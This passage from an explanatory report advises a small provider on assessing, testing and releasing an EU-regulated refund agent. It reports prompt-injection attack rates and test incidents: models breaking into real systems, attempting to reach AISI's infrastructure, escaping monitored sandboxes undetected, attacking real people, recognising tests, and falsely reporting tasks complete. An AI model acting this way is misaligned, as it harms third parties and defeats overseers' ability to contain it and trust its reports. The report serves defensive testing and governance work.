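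Accuracy figures have the same weakness. Even with the 267 errors, the agent would have handled 99.3% of the month's tasks correctly. If the errors were independent, about nine would occur each day and staff could correct them as customers or accountants noticed them, but here they share one cause and occur within two days. The provider should therefore record the loss from a single event and the number of cases that would fail together, as well as the average.

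The total loss grows if the provider has other customers. Suppose thirty similar retailers use the same agent, and an update to the underlying model causes the misreading. Together they would lose about €640,000 in two days. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) calls this accumulation risk for insurers, because one shared model or event could produce many claims at once.

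#### Why attackers break the first estimate

The calculation for the first pathway assumes a fixed rate of 5%, but attackers can try different wordings and keep the one that works. Doshi and colleagues point out that a persistent attacker may need only one success and can tailor attacks to particular defences. If an attacker finds a wording that the agent always obeys and learns which refunds pass the checks, the same 40 emails cost €8,000 a month. Success also attracts imitators, and if they raised the share of malicious emails to 1%, the monthly loss would be €80,000.

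An experiment described in *Regulating AI Agents* shows that the damage an agent causes depends heavily on the people it deals with. Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's offices, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. A second version, with better models and oversight tools, did much better in those offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

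A limit on losses is more reliable than an estimate of how often they will occur. At normal volume, with no limit except €200 per refund, the refund agent could pay out about €267,000 a day. A daily cap in the payment code would lower that figure, however good the emails became at deceiving the agent.

#### Why a second model is a weak check

If the provider had a second AI model review each refund, it would have to measure the "half" in the calculation on emails that had already fooled the first model, since the same wording may well fool both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five programs improved results less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

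*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how correlated models' errors are on forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.68 for two copies of the same model and 0.40 for two different models. By a standard formula, *n* forecasters whose errors have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ten copies of one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2.

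Researchers disagree on how much it helps to buy the second model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same company. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the provider made little difference, and two strong models from different companies failed together more often than two weak ones from the same company. Both papers found that better models tend to make more similar mistakes. An ordinary program that releases a refund only after the courier has scanned the parcel doesn't share these weaknesses, but it can't help when customers are allowed to keep the goods.

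### Choosing safeguards and owners

Doshi and colleagues sort safeguards into four groups. Some actions are always forbidden, some are compulsory, some may go ahead without approval, and some need a person's confirmation. Software outside the agent enforces these rules by checking each tool call before it runs. For the refund agent, the provider could forbid payments to any account other than the one that paid for the order, and require an email to the customer after every refund. Small refunds for parcels already returned could go ahead automatically, while a second refund to the same customer within a month could require confirmation.

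Whether an action can be reversed helps to decide which group it belongs in. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards is not enough if the remaining risk is unacceptable. A fraudster who uses prompt injection will disappear with the money, but the retailer knows the 267 customers involved in the policy error and could ask them for repayment. It may decide not to, since they did nothing wrong.

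| | Prompt injection | Misread policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | About one success a month, until attackers adapt | Rare, perhaps once in several years |
| Size | Up to €200 per refund | About €21,000 per event |
| Reversibility | Poor | Partial |
| Cases that fail together | Few at first, then every email with a wording that works | About 267 |
| Main safeguard | Fixed menus instead of email, and a daily cap on refunds | Trial of each new policy on old cases, and an alarm when refunds jump |
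| Owner | The provider's head of engineering | The retailer's customer-service manager for the trial, the provider's operations manager for the alarm |

An alarm that stopped payments after four hours would reduce the second loss from €21,000 to about €1,800. Each safeguard needs a named owner, because if an alarm goes to a shared mailbox on a Saturday, the payments may continue until Monday.

### When agents meet other agents

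Some pathways exist only because two agents interact. Suppose the courier firm has its own booking agent. The refund agent asks for a pick-up on Saturday, but the courier's agent reserves a slot on Monday and offers that instead. The refund agent has been told to get the earliest date, so it submits a new request, and the courier's agent reserves another slot. By Monday morning, they have reserved hundreds of slots to return one kettle, although both agents followed their instructions. A limit of two bookings per return would prevent this, but neither provider is likely to think of it if it examines only its own agent.

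This has happened on a larger scale with older software. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Nugteren cites a stock-market crash in which trading algorithms wiped out nearly $1 trillion within minutes, even though no individual system malfunctioned. The AEPD warns that loops between agents can repeat a biased decision thousands of times before anyone detects it.

Agents can also cause damage when they pass work to one another. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which agents further down some chains of delegation exceeded their authority more often, even as the chain completed more tasks. Summaries passed between agents can omit important facts, such as that a refund depends on the return of the goods. Pan and colleagues recommend checking every consequential action against the original authorisation instead of the previous agent's summary.

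These pathways differ from what *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls monoculture collapse, in which agents built on the same model fail on the same input without influencing each other. A provider can look for that weakness by testing its agent alone, but it has to test the agent against other agents, including some that behave badly, to find a booking loop.

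### Who does which part

Staes-Polet's *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on a report by the non-profit The Future Society, describes risk identification as becoming more specific along the supply chain. The model provider maps broad pathways, the agent provider works out particular scenarios, and the deployer does little more than fill in a form.

The EU's voluntary code of practice describes how providers of models with systemic risk should assess that risk. Signatories first identify the systemic risks their model could pose. They must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They then develop scenarios of how each risk could come about, use them to model the risk, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Finally, they compare the result with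 criteria for acceptable risk that they set in advance. This analysis would not cover harms as small as an agent misreading a refund policy.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires agent providers to do their part of this mapping only for high-risk agents. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update the assessment with data from actual use. It should first remove or reduce risks through design, then control those that remain, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. According to Nannini and colleagues, it must also obtain the model provider's documentation and account for the model's known limitations.

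Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For a recruitment agent, these include unfairly rejecting applicants because of their age. A purely financial loss like the retailer's €21,000 would generally fall outside the article, even if the refund agent were high-risk. The provider of any agent that handles money therefore needs a broader assessment than the one in the Act.

The provider of a high-risk agent can't ignore damage that could arise when the agent interacts with other agents, because the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes behaviour that results from interaction with other AI systems. Model providers' duties are less clear. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that the code of practice acknowledges risks that emerge only when agents interact, but doesn't explain how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for doing so.

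Involving the deployer takes more than a form. The retailer knows when its policy will change, how many refunds it pays on a normal day, and which mistakes would upset its customers most. It also has its own duties under the GDPR. The AEPD expects the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, here the retailer, to document where the data goes and which outside companies receive it. The small company needs the retailer's information to trace the second pathway, so its contract should require the retailer to announce policy changes in advance and help test them.

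## Testing the agent and deciding whether to release it

The pathways so far use assumed rates, such as an agent that obeys 5% of malicious emails. To replace these assumptions with measurements, the provider puts the agent into the same kind of situation many times, records how often it causes damage, and decides whether the result is good enough for release. Testing is voluntary for the refund agent, but Article 9 of the AI Act will require providers to test high-risk agents before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance.

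The tests an agent needs depend on how harm could arise. If the person instructing the agent wants something harmful, such as a retailer's employee who tells the refund agent to send customers fake payment reminders, the provider has to know whether the agent refuses. If an outsider, such as a customer, plants instructions in an email or on a web page (prompt injection), the provider has to know whether the agent ignores them. If nobody means any harm, as with the misread refund policy, the provider has to know whether the agent does its ordinary work correctly. Standardised tests, which have fixed tasks, settings and scoring, exist for all three cases, but a good score in one is weak evidence about the others.

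### Harmful requests

The best-known test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks is AgentHarm, which Andriushchenko and colleagues released in October 2024. It has 110 tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories that include fraud, harassment and cybercrime. The agent works with simulated tools. Scoring records whether the agent refused and, if it didn't, how much of the task it completed. The second measure matters because a trick that gets past a model's refusals can also leave its output too incoherent to finish the task.

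GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, refused about half of the tasks when the testers asked directly, and about one in seven when they used a standard jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules). These figures are out of date. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that testers at the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) had needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak for a newer generation of models, compared with minutes for an older one. They could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

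The amount of this testing a provider needs to do depends on who can give the agent instructions. Only the retailer's staff can instruct the refund agent, and it has few tools, so a few dozen requests written for those tools would cover most of what a dishonest employee might try. A general assistant that anyone can sign up for needs far more testing.

### Prompt injection

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is the older reference point for agents that read other people's text. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as an office, a bank and a travel agency, and 629 security cases that combine such tasks with an attacker's goal. It scores both whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's goal.

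In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used AgentDojo to test how easily outsiders could hijack an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked in 11% of cases. Testers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best worked in 81%. In a further trial on five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The agent was the same throughout, so a low attack success rate may only mean that the testers used weak attacks or made too few attempts.

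Competitions with prize money are one way to recruit people to attack an agent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes one built on AgentDojo tasks, with ten models, five defences and a first prize of $8,000. An attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's task, a stricter condition than the paper's automated attacks had to meet. Another competition that year, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), found widespread policy violations among leading agents.

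In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a larger and more recent set of figures from a three-week competition they ran with several AI companies, AISI and CAISI. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In each of the 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as a spoofed marketing email. In most scenarios, the attacker had to get the agent to carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

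Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Agents that call tools, as the refund agent does, were the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 4.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

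These rates don't transfer directly to an agent in service. Unlike a fraudster writing to a retailer, the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound for attacks with a single message. But a real fraudster can send a second email that builds on the agent's reply, which the competition didn't allow. All 13 models also have successors by now. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

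In the replays, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. This suggests that a small provider with time for only fifty attacks should collect ones that have beaten strong models. The provider should not assume that a cleverer model is safer, because the correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attack was too weak to distinguish from chance. A model's family mattered more.

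### Accidental harm on ordinary tasks

Tests of accidental harm are less developed, although the refund agent's largest single loss was accidental. The closest match is τ-bench, which the customer-service software company Sierra released in 2024. An agent handles requests to a simulated online shop or airline under a written policy, while another model plays the customer. A program then compares the final state of the database with what it should contain. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. It was also inconsistent, completing fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks eight times out of eight.

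Newer models do much better. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.2% of the retail tasks in the test's successor, τ²-bench. At that rate, the refund agent would still get about 5,500 of its 40,000 monthly tasks wrong. Most customer emails are probably simpler than the benchmark's tasks, so the agent should make fewer errors than that, but nobody can tell how many fewer from the benchmark alone.

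Such tests also measure success, but failures differ greatly in how much damage they do. An agent that asks a colleague to take over and an agent that pays €200 to the wrong person may both score zero. The provider therefore has to sort the failures by their consequences.

Open-ended trials can reveal failures that nobody thought to script. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an office vending machine trial, meant as a routine evaluation, in which the model offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) ask developers to rely less on static benchmarks and more on tests that reflect how people will use the agent. In their example, a lawyer asks an assistant to circulate a brief for feedback, and the assistant sends it to people outside the in-house team.

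The refund agent's provider could cheaply test the agent on the kind of work it will do by replaying a few thousand of the retailer's old complaint emails with a simulated payment interface. The retailer has years of these emails, and its staff know how each complaint should have been resolved. The emails contain personal data, so the two companies would first have to settle how the GDPR lets them use it.

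### Government tests and test standards

Government institutes have begun to test agents together. In July 2025 an international network of AI safety institutes, including those of Singapore, the UK, Japan and Canada, published its third joint exercise, the first on agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and the institutes used it to work out how to test agents rather than to rank models. AISI and CAISI later took part in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. In 2026 AISI agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on best practice in evaluation, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on understanding and managing AI risks. These arrangements improve methods, but none of them gives a small company a certificate for its agent.

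Few standards have been finished, and those are general. ISO, the international standards body, and its electrotechnical partner IEC published guidelines on testing AI-based systems in 2020 and a specification for measuring classifier performance in 2022, but neither was written for software that takes actions such as paying refunds.

The European standards that would spell out the AI Act's test requirements were still drafts in April 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. The one on quality management had completed its public enquiry, but those on risk management, on accuracy and robustness, and on cybersecurity had not yet started theirs. The accuracy standard specifies metrics and test frameworks and doesn't require an agent to give the same output every time. Nannini and colleagues found that the drafts don't cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up between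 sessions, or agents that find and connect to new tools by themselves. They also found almost no validated methods for measuring how several agents behave together. A provider that follows the finished standards would therefore still have to design most of its agent tests itself.

### Testing the whole configuration

A model's published score was measured in somebody else's set-up. The refund agent has its own system prompt, tools and payment code, and changing any of these can change the result. The provider should freeze the exact model version, instructions, tools, permissions and memory, give that combination a version number, and test it as a whole. If the model provider offers both a dated version and a name that always points to the latest one, both the tests and the released product should use the dated version. Otherwise customers may get a different agent from the one that passed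 the tests.

The provider also needs to test the agent where mistakes do no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real companies' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. After an incident of its own, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists what it changed before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs them. A safe test set-up for the refund agent would have a simulated payment interface, a mailbox that delivers nothing, and a courier website that exists only on the provider's computers. Before the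 first run, somebody should check that the set-up doesn't contain the live payment password.

Each test needs repeating, because an agent can respond to the same email differently on different days. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that went beyond its task and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, a tester who stopped after five would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

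Attackers need several tries too. An attack that works 5% of the time fails in 95% of single tests, so a provider that tries it once will usually conclude that the agent resists it. Over 20 tries, the probability that it works at least once is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A provider needs 59 tries to have a 95% chance of catching an attack that succeeds 5% of the time. Even at the 0.5% success rate that Dziemian and colleagues measured for the most resistant model, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts, and sending 140 emails costs almost nothing. In the competition, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

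Finally, the provider should keep the full transcript and configuration number of every run, including runs with no apparent problems, because it can't search for missed incidents later if it has kept only pass or fail marks. Anthropic found three of its four incidents only by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident while compiling those transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

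### How many runs are enough

A clean series of tests shows less than most people expect. If the agent fails in a share *p* of cases, the probability that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An agent that fails 1% of its tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. By the usual convention, which accepts a 5% chance of error, 300 tests without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above 1%, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of tests passed without a failure gives roughly the highest failure rate that the results leave possible.

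| Clean runs | Failure rate that remains possible | Failures in 40,000 monthly tasks | Loss if each is a wrong refund of €80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 400 | €32,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 | €3,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 | €320 |

The computing is manageable. At a minute each, 30,000 runs would take about three weeks one after another, or roughly a day on twenty copies of the agent. Getting 30,000 cases that really differ is harder. Suppose the provider writes 30 emails and runs each ten times. If the agent handles a given email the same way every time, the provider learns no more than it would from 30 runs, and a failure rate of nearly 10% remains possible. The runs are even less independent when testing for the misread policy. Testing thousands of emails under the current refund policy doesn't show how the agent will read next month's version, so the provider has to vary the policy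 text as well as the emails.

Test runs can't cover every path an agent might take. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps can take up to *k*ⁿ different paths, so five tools and ten steps allow almost 9.8 million. This is another reason to put the most important limits into ordinary code. To check that the payment code rejects everything above €200, a tester needs a few dozen well-chosen cases, such as €200.00, €200.01, a negative sum and two refunds for the same order, and the results don't vary with the model's output.

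### What undermines a score

Some tests are broken. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, a set-up mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own test infrastructure. A score from this test would not have measured the model's skill, but the transcript showed a lot about its conduct.

Scoring can also make an agent look better than it is. If the refund agent's mailbox connection is down during the injection tests, the agent reads no malicious emails and passes every test. AgentDojo therefore also checks whether the agent completed the user's task. Scores can be wrong, too, if they are based on what the agent reports. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which agents reported a task complete when the system's state showed it was not, so the scoring program should check the payment record,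 not the agent's closing message. The provider can test the scoring program by planting a wrong refund in a few runs.

An escape rate also depends on which runs are counted. AISI had models try to get out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain them, while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, adds that this figure excludes the runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of the total. About 16% of all runs therefore ended in an undetected escape. The 16% figure is more useful for predicting how the model behaves when asked to escape, and the 45% figure for judging the risk from a model that has already decided to try.

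Published tests also become less reliable over time. Their tasks and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the questions. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment but kept back most of the attacks, and they plan new rounds every quarter. A provider can guard against this by writing its own cases, keeping them off the internet, and comparing the agent's score on them with its score on public tasks of similar difficulty. A much higher score on the public tasks suggests that the model has memorised them.

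#### Models that recognise tests

The most awkward problem is that models notice when they are being tested. In one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was under evaluation, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such findings as part of a wider weakening of several properties that let people oversee AI systems.

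The 96% figure doesn't show how often awareness of a test changed behaviour, because a model that considers whether it is in a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is, and one that has may behave exactly as it would otherwise. Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect on behaviour by using tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour, and without one nobody knows how much to discount a good result.

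It would be a mistake to discount bad results in the same way, by dismissing a harmful action because the model thought nothing was real. AISI investigated this issue after Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

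Test recognition is probably less of a danger with the refund agent than with a model that might hide its behaviour, but it is easy to guard against. Emails from "Test Customer 1" about a product costing exactly €100 are easy to spot as tests, so the provider can use old customer emails instead, with their typing errors, odd attachments and half-remembered order numbers. After release, the provider can compare the share of requests the agent approves with the share it approved in testing. If the two differ and the customers' requests haven't changed, the tests did not show how the agent behaves in use.

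### Deciding on release

The provider should write down what counts as a pass before it runs the tests, because it is easy to dismiss a failure as unusual afterwards. The pass threshold depends on how much loss the parties can bear. If the retailer can accept €3,200 a month in wrong refunds, at €80 each, the agent can make 40 errors in 40,000 tasks, a rate of 0.1%. For that rate, the table above gives 3,000 clean runs.

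However, requiring zero failures can reject good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half of what the retailer tolerates, would still fail at least once in 3,000 runs about 78% of the time. If the provider allows up to three failures, it needs about 7,750 runs for the same assurance, but it rejects fewer good agents. The provider can justify either rule, but not switching from one to the other after seeing the results.

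A rule for the refund agent might look like this:

| Test | Pass mark | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payment code: amounts above €200, repeat payments, daily cap | Nothing gets through | No release until the code is fixed |
| 7,750 old customer cases, under several versions of the refund policy | At most three wrong refunds | The agent drafts refunds and staff approve them |
| 50 prompt injections, 60 tries each | No undue payment and no leaked data | Fixed menus replace free-text email |
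| 3,000 courier bookings, some with an uncooperative booking agent | Never more than two bookings per return | The agent loses access to the courier's website |

The right-hand column is the important one because a company that has spent a year on a product will find it hard to scrap if the only alternative is to release it. Narrower permissions give the company a third choice. If the agent fails the injection test, the provider can remove free-text email and keep the rest. It then has to test the narrower version, since that is a new configuration, but removing the permission will also have removed many pathways.

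Releasing the agent gradually can also reduce the risk. Gabriel and colleagues suggest letting trusted testers use an agent under real conditions before everyone else. The retailer could give the refund agent 5% of its mail, or 2,000 tasks a month, and have staff check every result. A month without a failure would lower the highest plausible failure rate on ordinary tasks to about 0.15%. It would provide almost no evidence about prompt injection, because at the rate assumed earlier only two of those 2,000 emails would contain an injection.

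A test threshold becomes less reliable when a provider can repeat the test until the agent passes. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If a team makes ten superficial changes that don't improve the agent and repeats the series after each one, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result. The provider should therefore keep records of every series, including the failed ones, and use new test cases after each repair.

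#### The written account of remaining risk

Whoever approves the release should sign a short document that sets out which risks remain. The largest developers already publish longer documents of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts with the ways the company's models could cause catastrophic harm, sets out its argument as numbered claims with evidence for each, and then gives an overall assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

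For the refund agent, a document of two or three pages would be enough. It should identify the configuration, list the tests with all their results, give the failure rates that the tests have not ruled out, expressed in tasks and in euros, and record which pathways were not tested and why. "We tested 50 injections in English and German, but no instructions hidden in photographs" is more useful to the retailer than an assurance that the agent is secure. The document should also name the person who accepted the remaining risk, preferably someone who does not lead the team that built the agent.

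How much an outside review adds depends on its terms. The research organisation METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from the company's own internal report and that Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the text. These disclosures let readers judge how much weight to give the review, so a small provider that hires a testing firm should also publish what the firm saw and who could have blocked publication.

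### Changes that call for new tests

A test result is no longer valid once the agent changes. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider to carry out a new conformity assessment (the procedure by which it shows that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, it becomes the provider.

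Because of the words "foresee or plan", much depends on what the provider wrote down at the start. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases. An agent that picks among tools in a documented list, looks up documents or uses what it read earlier in a conversation isn't undergoing a substantial modification, provided the provider anticipated, tested and documented that behaviour. If the agent keeps learning after release, so that the model itself changes, that may well be a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered it. The hardest case is drift, in which the agent's behaviour changes without anyone deliberately changing the agent. For example, it may find new ways to combine its tools or build up a memory that slowly alters how it treats people.

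If the recruitment agent's provider documented that recruiters can adjust the weight given to work experience, and tested the whole range, a recruiter who changes the setting does not modify the agent in the legal sense. But if the agent stores notes on past hires and after six months ranks applicants from certain universities higher, the provider has a problem, because the agent changed without an update and on no particular date.

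The EU's general product rules don't help much here. The European Commission's Blue Guide to those rules treats a software update as creating a new product if three conditions are met: the update changes the product's functions or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard has changed or the risk has grown, and the company makes the modified product available. Its drafters had discrete updates in mind, but some agents change continuously. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest tension in the present framework. The Commission has a mandate to issue guidance on substantial modification, but when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the guidance had no date and agents were not on the agenda.

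Until guidance comes, a provider can make drift measurable. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving numbered snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules at fixed intervals, and comparing its current behaviour with its behaviour at the original assessment. They also recommend setting limits beyond which an alarm triggers a new assessment, and having a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. Without snapshots, a provider can't distinguish drift from the ordinary variation in an agent's answers.

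Statistics can help a provider decide when a rise in errors needs investigating. Suppose the recruitment agent made 10 errors on a fixed set of 1,000 test applications when it was released. If the test is repeated every week and nothing has changed, chance alone will usually produce between 4 and 16 errors. A result of 20 or more would occur by chance only about once in five or six years, so it is a reasonable point to stop and look for a cause. The test set has to stay the same for this comparison to work, so the provider needs a second set of fresh applications for release decisions.

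The refund agent isn't high-risk, so no change to it is a substantial modification in the legal sense. The practical question is the same, though, and the provider can answer it in advance with a list:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New version of the underlying model | Everything |
| New or reworded refund policy | Old customer cases under the new text, before it takes effect |
| New tool or wider permission | The pathways it opens, alone and in combination with existing tools |
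| Higher refund limit or daily cap | The payment code, and the loss calculation behind the thresholds |
| Newly published type of attack | Prompt injections, with the new attack included |
| Drift alarm or actual damage | The affected tasks at once, then everything if the cause remains unclear |

Companies will most want to skip the first row, because new models arrive every few weeks and usually do better on average. A model that does better on average can still have a new weakness in one area. If the full series of tests costs too much to run that often, the agent provider can keep using the old version for longer, provided that the model provider still offers it.

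## Making an agent identifiable to those it deals with

Once released, the refund agent deals with companies that were not involved in testing it, such as the courier firm whose website it uses. To make the agent identifiable, the provider has to decide what outsiders should be able to learn about it, attach that information to the agent's requests in a form that is hard to fake, and give outsiders a way to check it.

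### What to identify

An agent identifier can point to the provider, the product, the version, the running instance (one copy of the agent at work on one task) or the principal. Engineers discussed the choice in San Francisco in November 2026, at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the debate and gives several reasons for identifying an agent. Knowing who was involved, and with what authority, helps settle who is liable. A website that recognises an agent can serve it more efficiently and separate legitimate requests from malicious ones. A site funded by advertising also has a commercial interest in knowing that a visitor will never look at an advertisement.

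These purposes require different information, and Flanagan adds that some may not require identifying the agent at all. For the courier firm, they might look like this:

| What the courier firm wants to do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|
| Limit a flood of bookings | The provider or product, so it can count requests from one source |
| Report a fault that began last Tuesday | The version |
| Complain about one particular booking | The instance or task |
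| Send a bill for wasted trips | The principal, or a provider that will pass the bill on |
| Let the agent charge the retailer's account | What the retailer has authorised the agent to do |

Flanagan notes that the standards community has not always distinguished clearly between a piece of software and one running instance of it. The difference matters if, for example, thirty retailers use the refund agent and one copy starts making senseless bookings. A courier firm that can recognise only the product then has to block all thirty.

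*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for instances, such as a single chat session. It compares this to aircraft, where an identifier picks out a particular Boeing 747 and people can also look up information about 747s in general. Similarly, someone about to deal with an AI system could check its safety certifications, and an investigator could use the identifier as a starting point. But Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that agents can split, merge or run as identical copies, so a scheme has to work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as one that exists for 20 years.

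The refund agent could include in every request a stable identifier for the provider and product, the version, and a task number (a trace identifier) that only the provider can interpret. It would name the retailer only when the courier firm needs to know whom to bill.

### Names, address lists and signatures

The simplest way to identify an agent is by name. Every request from a browser normally includes a user-agent header, a line of text naming the software that sent it. The provider could put the refund agent's name there, but anyone else could copy it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, describes a further difficulty. An agent that works through the Chromium browser may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, so the same header is needed for both compatibility and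 identification.

A provider can also publish the internet addresses its agent uses. These are harder to fake than a name, because the website sends its response back to the address. But small companies usually rent servers from a cloud platform, so a published address may identify the platform better than the company renting it. Dedicated addresses are expensive and can have a bad reputation from earlier use. Address lists also don't help much when an agent runs on its user's own computer, since its requests come from the user's home or office connection.

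A password for each website would solve some of these problems, but the provider would have to arrange one with every courier firm before the first booking. A provider could do this with a few partners, but not across the whole web.

A provider can identify its agent by signing the agent's requests. The provider uses a private key to compute a signature from parts of the request. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The IETF published the general method, HTTP Message Signatures, as RFC 9421 in February 2024. A working group called Web Bot Auth is now adapting it to automated visitors, and the draft by Meunier and Major is the group's main protocol document.

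The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group covers agents that use websites on people's behalf. It excludes interfaces built for programs, so if the courier firm offered one, the refund agent would need another way to identify itself there. The charter set a target of April 2026 for submitting the technical specification for approval, but the specification was still a working-group draft in September.

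### One courier booking, step by step

Before the first booking, the small company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key on its server and publishes the public key in a list at a fixed location on its own domain. A customer then reports a cracked kettle, and the agent fills in the courier firm's booking form.

1. **Signing.** The company's software computes a signature that covers the courier firm's domain, the location of the key list, the times at which the signature was created and expires, and a fingerprint of the key. For a booking, it should also cover the page address and a digest of the form (a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents).
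2. **Key look-up.** The courier firm's server reads the location of the key list from the request, fetches the list over an encrypted connection, and finds the key with the right fingerprint. It stores the list, so the next booking needs no fetch.
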